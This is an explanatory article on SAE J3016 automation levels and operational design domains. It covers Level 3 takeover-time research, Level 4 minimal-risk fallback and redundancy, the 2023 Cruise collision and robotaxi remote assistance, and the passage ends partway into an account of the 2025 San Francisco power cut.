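# Automation levels and operational design domains: what limits an automated vehicle's authority to drive

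## The driving task, the six levels and the operational design domain

An automated vehicle is a motor vehicle whose hardware and software can do some or all of the work of driving. Its level of driving automation and its operational design domain (ODD) limit what it may do without a human. The level, a number from 0 to 5, specifies which parts of driving the person does, which parts the system does, and who has to act when something goes wrong. The ODD is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as certain roads, a top speed, dry weather and daylight. A car that may drive itself only on motorways in good weather has no authority to do so on a country lane, or on a motorway in a blizzard.

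The standard definitions of automation levels and operational design domains are in J3016, a document from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), imposes no requirements, and its use is voluntary. The vocabulary has also spread beyond engineering. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that car buyers consider the levels when choosing a vehicle, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them internally and in public.

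### The dynamic driving task

SAE International bases the levels on the dynamic driving task (DDT), the real-time work of driving in traffic. The task excludes choosing a destination, route or departure time, so a passenger who types an address into a taxi's screen is not driving. The 2016 edition lists six components of the task: steering; speeding up and slowing down; monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, signals and gestures. SAE calls the monitoring and responding components together "object and event detection and response".

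Steering and speed control require some perception. A lane-centring function has to detect the lane markings, and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap, has to detect the car ahead, but neither has to notice a child about to step out between parked vehicles. SAE draws the driving task as nested loops. The inner loop covers steering, speed control and the limited sensing they need, and the loop around it covers everything else a driver watches for. A Level 1 system handles either the steering or the speed control part of the inner loop, a Level 2 system handles the whole inner loop, and a system at Level 3 or above handles both loops.

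J3016 covers only systems that perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance act only briefly and don't change the driver's role, so SAE excludes them from the levels. A car with only these systems is Level 0. SAE reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the hardware and software can together perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

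SAE defines the DDT fallback as the response when a failure affects the driving or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. The person or the system either takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE treats the fallback as separate from driving because a system may be able to do one but not the other.

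Its 2016 examples show how much the fallback can vary. If adaptive cruise control cuts out, the driver resumes the full task. If a Level 3 traffic-jam system reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who steers around the wreck. Nobody stops the car, so there is no minimal risk condition. If a driverless Level 4 vehicle has a failure in a city centre, the system itself switches on the hazard flashers, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

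### The six levels

| Level and its 2021 name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Limited domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
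| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No |

SAE draws its most important line between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the automated driving system. According to a public chart from SAE International (2021), the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly up to Level 2, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. At Level 3, that person must drive when the feature requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the feature never requires anyone to take over.

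Carmakers often market systems as "Level 2+", usually meaning hands-free driving under supervision. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, rejected the label in an interview with the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021): "There are no in-betweens!" She argued that a system is not an automated driving system if a person has to keep paying attention in case it errs, even if it drives well most of the time.

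Levels 3 and 4 also differ in who is responsible for the fallback. A Level 3 system relies on a fallback-ready user, who may stop watching the road but must respond promptly to a request to intervene, the system's notice to take over. How well people do this has to be tested by experiment. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help, and its maker may prevent the people on board from taking over if that lowers the risk of a crash. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having an unlimited operational design domain, and the meaning of "unlimited" is disputed.

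### How level and domain work together

J3016 defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. For example, a motorway feature might need a physical barrier between carriageways and no pedestrians. SAE makes the domain part of a feature's definition, since a feature is what a driving automation system does at a particular level within a particular domain.

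The level therefore only partly defines a vehicle's authority to drive, which also depends on its domain. One of SAE's examples of Level 4 is a driverless vehicle that stays inside a corporate campus and carries passengers along a route set by a dispatcher. A robotaxi that may go to any address in a large city, at any hour, is also Level 4, because both vehicles perform the whole driving task and handle their own fallback within a limited domain. Extending the campus vehicle's domain to the surrounding city could take years of engineering and testing, but the vehicle would still be Level 4.

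A feature's level can also change while its domain stays the same. If a maker gives a Level 3 motorway feature the ability to bring the car safely to a stop whenever driving cannot continue, the feature becomes Level 4, even though it operates on the same roads, at the same speeds and in the same weather. The person in the seat, who previously had to stay awake and ready to take over, may now sleep.

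Systems on the market often have narrow operational design domains. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) says that, until recently, the German Level 3 systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at no more than 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz has since raised the limit of its Drive Pilot, which is still Level 3, to 95 km/h in Germany. The United Nations regulation for Level 3 systems now allows up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, though only a few countries have written that into national law.

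### What the number does not measure

SAE assigns levels to features and counts only the feature in use at the moment. A single car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, lane centring combined with cruise control at Level 2, and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3. With all of them switched off, its owner is driving at Level 0. The phrase "a Level 4 car" is therefore reasonably accurate only for what SAE calls an ADS-dedicated vehicle, one that its makers designed to run on a Level 4 or 5 system for every trip. Such a vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals.

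The level also depends on how the maker designed the feature, not on how it performs on the road. SAE defines the roles of driver and system by what the design expects of each. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype that makes mistakes every day is still Level 4. A Level 2 feature remains Level 2 even if it covers ten thousand kilometres without a correction from its supervisor, because its maker designed it to need supervision.

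An observer therefore cannot work out a car's level just by watching it, and has to learn what the maker intended. Product names are a poor guide. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* (2026) reports that Tesla agreed to call the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and the UK after Germany's transport ministry objected that drivers must stay attentive throughout. The maker's choice of level is not always purely technical either, since manufacturers become liable at Level 3, according to S&P Global. Critics of the levels have emphasised this point.

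A higher level does not mean a safer or smarter system. BMW plans to launch a Level 2 package called Symbiotic Drive in Germany in early 2027. According to TechRadar, it will handle turns, right-of-way situations, roundabouts and lane changes in town. Town driving is much harder than driving on a dry motorway at 60 km/h, where a Level 3 system could already do all the driving. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Both companies found that customers got more from supervised systems that work in more places.

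The level identifies who has to catch an error, but how often errors happen depends on the particular system and the conditions it meets. A Level 0 car with good emergency braking and an alert driver may well be safer than a poor Level 3 system. SAE warns in its description of J3016 that the document "is not a safety standard".

### One trip, three features

Take a trip that begins on a residential street, joins a motorway, runs into heavy snow there and ends in a city centre.

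In a car with a Level 2 feature like Symbiotic Drive, which supports the driver on all of these roads, the person is the driver for the entire trip under J3016, because they must watch the road at every moment. This is true even if the feature steers and brakes for nearly the whole distance. In the snow the feature may lose the lane markings and disengage, and the person, who was already the driver, then has to steer and brake too.

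The Level 3 car has a German-style feature that works only on approved motorways in good weather. It will not engage on the home street, so the person drives. On the dry motorway, the person switches it on and the system drives. The person can do something else but must remain ready to take over. When snow sets in, conditions fall outside the operational design domain and the system issues a request to intervene. Under SAE's 2016 text, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that request, so the system remains the driver until the person takes the wheel. The person then drives through the snow and into the city centre, where the feature is also unavailable.

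The third car has a Level 4 feature whose domain includes the suburb, the motorway and the city centre, but not snow. The system drives on the home street and on the motorway, and everyone aboard is a passenger. Snow ends its authority to drive, as it did for the Level 3 system, but the Level 4 system performs the fallback itself by leaving the motorway or pulling onto the shoulder and parking. If the car has a steering wheel, someone aboard may then choose to take over as the driver. If it has none, the passengers wait for the weather to clear or for the operator to send a driver. SAE International also allows a remote driver, a person who drives the vehicle from elsewhere, to operate a driverless vehicle while it is temporarily outside its domain. Once the car reaches the city centre, where there is no snow, the system can drive again.

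If that Level 4 domain covered only the city centre, the person would have to drive on the street, on the motorway and through the snow, and the system would take over only for the last stretch. The system would still be Level 4, but it would no longer drive most of the trip.

### Editions of J3016

SAE International published the first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in 2014 as an information report with detailed definitions for only the top three levels. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA had proposed competing levels in 2013, and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had also proposed its own. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, compared the three schemes in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* and judged that SAE's best matched its five criteria.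 SAE's September 2016 edition kept the names and numbers of the levels, clarified the distinctions between the lower ones, and made "operational design domain" the preferred term for much of what SAE had earlier called a "driving mode". The June 2018 edition added terms, corrected a few errors and expanded the discussion of points that readers often misunderstood.

SAE wrote the April 2021 edition with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, through a working group formed in 2018. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes, along with new terms for remote support. According to the Open Road Law Blog's summary, remote assistance is guidance to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, while remote driving is driving by a person outside the vehicle. The edition also labelled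 Levels 1 and 2 "driver support". ISO published its matching text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), that August as PAS 22736.

A standards reseller's catalogue lists a newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as the current revision, dated 20 September 2026. SAE has replaced the short level names, several of which ("partial", "high", "full") read like marks on a scale, with descriptions of who does what. Level 4, for example, becomes automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, which are in the body of the document, but they match every row of the table above. The German standards institute DIN lists a project to revise the 2021 ISO text that began in August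 2023.

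## Level 3: handing the driving back to a person

A Level 3 handover depends on the fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European online glossary, gives the standard's 2021 definition of this user as someone who is qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. A sleeping adult does not meet this definition, but experiments are needed to determine whether an alert adult does after half an hour of answering email.

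### A handover, step by step

Before the system starts, the person is an ordinary driver. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces J3016's division of roles, in which the driver checks that the vehicle is ready and decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on.

Manufacturers try to keep the user ready to take over. Thubron reported in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* that people using the American version of Drive Pilot could play games or watch videos on the central display. They could not nap or move their seats, and a camera monitored whether they were ready to respond.

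Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway when the system detects that a sensor has failed or that the approved stretch of road is about to end. It issues a request to intervene, usually some mix of sound, light and vibration. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires any display the person was using for other activities to shut off at the same moment.

The system keeps driving after it issues a takeover request. Researchers use the term "time budget" for the interval between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit. In that time the person has to notice the signal, put down whatever they are holding, look up, work out what is happening, get their hands and feet to the controls, and act. At Level 3 the user also decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, so they may choose to end the trip. If the user does nothing, what happens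 next depends on how the manufacturer designed the car.

Some takeovers begin without a request. The definition of the fallback-ready user covers evident vehicle failures, so a person who feels a tyre burst has to respond even if the car gives no signal. People may also step in because they dislike what the system is doing. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, using a driving simulator with expert participants on urban streets. They feared that unrequested interventions could make automated driving less safe.

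Level 2 has no such sequence. The driver is already watching the road and has to notice and correct the feature's errors even if the car gives no warning. Koopman argued in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safety at this level is making sure the human supervisor can intervene effectively when needed, which is "easier said than done". Level 3 frees the driver from supervising by relying on the system to recognise its own limits. If it fails to recognise one, it issues no request, and the person may be watching a film and miss an error they might have caught at Level 2.

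### How far the car travels in the time budget

In slides on the University of Tsukuba website, Toshiyuki Inagaki, who researches automation and human control, gives the example of a car that warns its user ten seconds before automated driving ends. In that time, the car travels 167 m at 60 km/h and 333 m at 120 km/h. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the UN regulation now allows, it would travel 361 m.

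| Speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 7 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 79 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m |

These figures are for a car that holds its speed. A car that brakes while it waits for the user travels less far and has more time.

The distances also show how early the system has to detect a problem. It can request a handover kilometres before the end of an approved road because the map shows where the road ends. A crashed lorry is not on the map, so to give ten seconds' warning at 130 km/h, the car would have to detect the lorry from more than 361 m away and determine at that range that it could not deal with it. At 60 km/h it would need less than half the distance.

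### How quickly people take over

In the standard experiment, a volunteer does another task in a driving simulator while the automation drives, and then receives a request to take over. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues described four response times: how long the person takes to move their gaze, to get their eyes on the road, to put their hands on the wheel, and to intervene. The last is the takeover time. Gold's team counted an intervention as starting when the person turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake to 10% of its travel, and several later teams adopted the same thresholds.

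Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 such studies in 2017. The time budgets ranged from 0 to 30 seconds, with a mean of 6.37. The 87 takeover times in the review ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds and averaged 2.96. People took longer to take over when they had more time. The mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds with a budget of 7.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

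To find out what caused the differences, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same study. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. People who had already done one takeover were one second faster the next time. In a handful of studies, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, and people who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer. Age had no consistent effect. The team recommended that carmakers not allow handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, and suggested mounted displays as a safer option.

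Drivers took over in about three seconds on average, but the studies give limited assurance that ten seconds is enough. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and practice made them faster, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go months between urgent requests. Only five studies used a real car, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, people in a simulator know they cannot be hurt and may feel less need to hurry.

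The reported mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds excludes the participants who sometimes failed to react at all. This matters because crashes come from slow responses, and a driver who has fallen asleep would take far longer than the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more widely spread times (a correlation of 0.82), so averages give some information about slow responders. But they warned that their analysis could not estimate the likelihood of a crash or show what time budget is safe.

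### Touching the wheel and driving well

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, and a person can brake hard within two seconds without having checked the mirrors. Zhang and colleagues measured only time, but they cited several experiments, including Gold's, in which people under heavy mental load or with short time budgets reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. A fast takeover therefore often means that the situation left the person no time to respond better.

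With more time, people assess the traffic, check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. In the meta-analysis, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds where there was little urgency. People in the less urgent situations were slower mostly because they had more time, so Zhang and colleagues advised against treating a short takeover time as a design target. They wanted cars to give people enough time, through longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

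Reviews differ on how much time a driver needs to take over. Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler compared eleven studies in 2015 and concluded that longer time budgets led to better takeovers, and that less than 7 seconds was insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Marcel Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2017 and thought 10 seconds seemed adequate, though they added that the driver's state and the circumstances affect how well a person can take over. Both figures are more than twice the average time to the driver's first input. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 145 m between a first input at three seconds and the end of a seven-second budget, and over that distance the driver may have their hands on the wheel without yet understanding the surrounding traffic.

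Measuring the quality of a takeover requires different data, such as the shortest time to collision or the hardest acceleration after the person takes control. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to publish these data along with the takeover time for each event, so that later reviews could study the slowest and worst takeovers directly.

### When nobody answers

Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who helped create an influential scale of automation levels in the 1970s, objected to the definition of Level 3. They wrote that under the 2016 edition of J3016, the system asks the person to take over and disengages after an appropriate time. This could leave nobody driving, because the person might fail to notice the request, understand the situation, decide what to do, or carry out the decision.

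They compared ways of designing the request by giving each outcome a value. Let p be the probability that the user takes over in time, a the benefit when that happens, and c the cost of a car that neither person nor system controls. The 2016 design is then worth

ap − c(1 − p).

Now suppose that the system disengages only once it has confirmed that the person is driving, and otherwise does what it can to bring the car to a stop. If b is the benefit of that attempt, the design is worth

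ap + b(1 − p).

The user gets the same warning and time to respond in both designs, so the probability p that they respond is the same. The second design is better by (b + c)(1 − p), which is positive whenever some users fail to respond and an attempted stop is better than an uncontrolled car.

Two other designs ranked below the one that attempts a stop. In one, the user can refuse the request to take over, for example because they do not feel able to handle the situation, and the system then tries to stop the car. It still disengages if the user does not respond, so it does not protect people who have not noticed the request. The worst design tells the user to take over immediately and then disengages. Fewer people respond in time, and those who do drive worse.

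Inagaki and Sheridan also considered cars that brake slightly when they issue the request. Braking alerts the person and gives them more time to take over, and it improves the 2016 design. In designs where the system attempts a stop if the person doesn't take over, the benefit depends on whether the person or the system handles emergencies better. If the system does, braking may make things worse by prompting more people to take over and do it badly.

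The algebra is simple, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, since almost anything is better than an uncontrolled car. The size of the advantage depends on 1 − p, the share of requests that go unanswered, and the published averages exclude those cases. Even a small share could matter a great deal on a motorway, where an uncontrolled car can do serious harm. The two engineers cited an aviation accident as evidence that the problem is real. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot sometimes overcorrected, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Most car drivers have much less training than an airline pilot.

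They concluded that J3016 lacked a level between 3 and 4. The 2014 edition had described a system that warns the driver several seconds ahead and, if the driver does not respond, reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. They proposed either restoring that category or rewriting Level 3 to include it.

But a maker can build the missing step into a Level 3 car without waiting for a new definition. The UN regulation has moved in this direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes the amendment that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car tries to bring itself to a safe stop. Such a car need not count as Level 4, because it still relies on the user to take over and uses the manoeuvre only if the user fails to do so. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished their preferred design from Level 4 in the same way.

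This answers their main objection if the maker includes the manoeuvre and it works. A buyer cannot tell from the Level 3 label alone whether a car has it. Stopping also carries risks, particularly in a live motorway lane. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticised J3016's term for the state the car is supposed to reach, "minimal risk condition", as ambiguous. An automatic stop also does not help a user who answers the request promptly and then swerves into the next lane.

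### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both left Level 3 out of their refreshed flagship models. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements for a Level 3 system in December 2021 and began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. The American version worked only on certain motorway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American owners had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it.

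In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz decided to leave Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class, and later out of the EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a better one was two or three years away. Supply was also a problem because Mercedes-Benz had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. That autumn its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that the company had been too early. Perez quoted him in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* as saying that a company in that position learns it must "work on what the customer really wants".

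BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in 2024, at a price that TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* gives as €6,000. BMW dropped it with the April 2026 update of the 7 Series in favour of Level 2 assistance. The Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3 and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, as long as the driver watches the road. S&P Global reported that Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, told reporters in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if it became commercially viable. BMW also cited the cost of developing the system and meeting regulatory requirements, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme, AutoDrive, in 2025.

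The reasons BMW and Mercedes-Benz gave in 2026 were commercial, and neither company said its customers had failed to take over when asked. In 2021, however, BMW cited safety concerns when it withdrew a pledge to offer Level 3 in the iX, an electric SUV (Fortune, 2021). The commercial and safety problems are probably connected. Restricting the system to low speeds, good weather and approved roads makes a handover much easier, because the car covers less ground while it waits and meets fewer surprises, but it also makes the system unavailable for most of its owner's driving. Raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h makes the feature more useful on a motorway but more than doubles the distance the car covers during a handover of the same length.

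Other companies are still preparing systems that let people look away from the road. General Motors will introduce an eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, then extend it to full-size SUVs, light pickups and crossovers, according to Walford (2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). GM has given no date for the wider rollout. Volkswagen's Chinese business has begun Level 3 tests under a permit from Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

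Reports differ on what Mercedes-Benz will do next. Perez wrote that it plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Auto.cz reported that it is still working on a Level 3 successor, MB.Drive Pilot, which would run at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. Georges Massing, who heads its driver-assistance development, said in June that the company was not giving up on Level 3. In October Burzer called such a version a possible step for the coming years but gave no date. In the meantime Mercedes-Benz is selling a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. Bierenkoven reported in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected California owners would get the new system, which follows a route from address to address, in December 2026. Burzer expects Level 4 to reach the company's production cars some time after 2030.

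## Level 4: stopping safely with no driver to call on

A Level 4 system cannot hand the driving to anyone. The passenger may be asleep in the back seat, and robotaxis often drive to their next pickup empty. Some Level 3 cars can stop automatically if the user ignores a request to intervene, but a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever a trip cannot continue.

### From fault to minimal risk condition

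The fallback begins when the system detects a failure or a domain exit, which happens when conditions no longer satisfy the operational design domain. Monitoring software checks for signs of failure such as a brake unit that delivers less pressure than the computer requested, a camera image that has gone dark, or a processor that has stopped sending its regular signal. Fog can trigger the fallback even when every part of the car works. The system then has three broad options.

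| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability, for example more slowly, to a depot or a better stopping place | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | A second failure on the way |
| Pull over and stop | Braking, steering, and sensing towards the roadside | Hitting someone the system has not detected |
| Stop in the lane | Braking and sensing ahead | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |

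J3016 does not prescribe any one of these. Its minimal risk condition may be a stop in the travel lane, a stop off the road or a return to the depot, depending on the failure, the domain and the traffic. A system can also move down the table if the situation worsens. For example, a car that has lost one sensor might head slowly for a lay-by, then stop where it is if a second sensor fails.

Hans and Walter (2025) note in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that an automated system can often resume driving after stopping in a minimal risk condition, and needs outside help only when it cannot.

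### Backups for brakes, steering, power and computing

In an ordinary car, the driver's muscles are part of the backup. If the brake booster fails, pressing the pedal harder still slows the car, and if the electric steering assistance fails, the wheel still turns. A driverless car needs a second way to brake and a second way to steer. Both need a power supply separate from the main systems' supply, because two brake units on one circuit will both fail if that circuit does. The car also needs a second computer that can finish a stop if the main one fails, but it doesn't need to be able to handle a whole trip.

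Makers do not have to duplicate everything. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that the hardware a car needs depends on what its maker wants it to do after a fault. A car that must keep driving with reduced ability needs more equipment that still works after the fault than one that only has to stop. They make that choice part of the design and score each design on what the car can still do after each fault.

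For sensing, they combine the contributions q of the working sensors as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

so that each extra sensor adds less than the one before. For computing, power, braking and the other functions, they take the best surviving unit. The score for the whole capability is that of its weakest part, measured against the undamaged design. Excellent cameras therefore cannot make up for dead brakes.

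Suppose a lidar contributes 0.7 to the forward view and a camera 0.6. Their combined score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the lidar fails, the camera's 0.6 is 68% of the original score. A maker that requires at least 80% of the original score to continue driving and 50% to make a stop would have to stop the car. Adding a radar that contributes 0.5 would raise the score without the lidar to 0.80, or 91% of the original, and the car could continue.

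Ferreira and Fallahi also apply the test separately for each direction. This affects whether a car should pull over or stop in its lane, since a car that has lost its right-hand sensors may still detect enough ahead to brake but not enough to move right.

The study's sensing formula is not a probability model. Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar at the same time, and engineers have to model such shared causes separately. The case study also uses invented values for a generic vehicle. In it, removing parts alone saved little, while moving sensors and merging functions cut the modelled lifetime cost by up to 5.55%. The study's reasoning about what each backup is for is useful, but its results don't show how much redundancy a real robotaxi needs.

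### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

That evening a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing the junction of Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

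Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Exponent found that the system had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had not recognised that the woman was under the car. After a minor side impact, leaving the lane is a reasonable response because it clears the road and protects the passengers. Here the car had already stopped, and moving again risked injuring the woman further. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

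None of the backups described above would have prevented this, because the brakes, steering and computers worked and the system used them to carry out the wrong manoeuvre. The case also shows why a maker cannot rank the three responses in a fixed order. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but only if the system knows what is around and beneath the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused the company of withholding footage of the second movement, an accusation Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so they would stay stopped after crashes of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

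### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, the vehicle still does the driving. An assistant might tell a stopped robotaxi that it may cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry. If the person instead uses a wheel and pedals at a desk to take the robotaxi round the lorry, that is remote driving.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, uses remote assistance and says its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The exception is an Event Response Team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped car. Hans and Walter list Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as another user of remote assistance. They say companies likely choose it because it fits into an existing automated system with few changes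 and makes lower demands on hardware, software and the network.

A remote driver depends on a fast, stable video link. At 50 km/h a car covers about 3.5 m during a quarter-second delay, so the driver is always reacting to where the car was. An assistant advising a stationary car can tolerate much longer delays. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, including how often they intervene and how long the network delay is. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that delays varied by company and that none of the seven disclosed how often its staff intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much a fleet depends on remote staff.

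Hans and Walter argue that a fleet's operational design domain should determine which kind of support it uses. Their example is a driverless lorry that travels between depots, mostly on motorways, with short stretches of ordinary road at each end. Following the German PEGASUS project, they divide its domain into six layers: the road, its signs and signals, temporary changes to these, moving objects, weather, and communications.

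Remote driving suits roadworks and crash scenes better than remote assistance. A remote driver can take over and follow temporary signs or a worker's hand signals, whereas an assistant can help only after the lorry has stopped, possibly in a live lane. Remote driving is also better on a long stretch without lane markings, where an assistant would have to solve one local problem after another. At a toll or weigh station, the lorry is moving slowly or standing still, so an assistant's advice is generally enough. Neither kind of support helps much when a car suddenly cuts in, because nobody could take over in time and the automated system has to cope alone.

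Remote drivers are better at making sense of snow-covered signals, although they see them through the lorry's own cameras, but remote assistants are better at changing the route ahead of a forecast storm. Patchy mobile coverage clearly favours assistance, because it breaks the area in which remote driving is possible into what Hans and Walter call "ODD-Islands".

These results come from reasoning through a single use case, without a trial, and they leave out legal limits. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the analysis gives the remote driver considerable credit for human judgement. It still explains why one answer won't suit every fleet. A city robotaxi meets far more roadworks than a motorway lorry, which by this reasoning favours remote driving for the robotaxi. But if the city's mobile network fails, neither kind of remote help is available.

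### How many people for how many cars

Waymo (2026) reported in a company post that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its fleet had 3,000 vehicles, so there was about one agent for every 43.

Such a ratio works as long as few cars need help at once. If N cars each send r requests an hour and each request takes m minutes, the average number of busy agents is

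N × r × m / 60.

The companies have not published how often their cars request help, so this example assumes that each car makes one request an hour and that each request takes one minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then keep 50 agents busy, and 70 would be enough. If 800 of those cars met the same problem in the same city and each made six requests an hour, they would need 80 agents. The other 2,200 would need about 37, so 70 agents could not keep up. Cars would have to wait, and a waiting car might block others, which would then need help too.

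### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and would wait until someone answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

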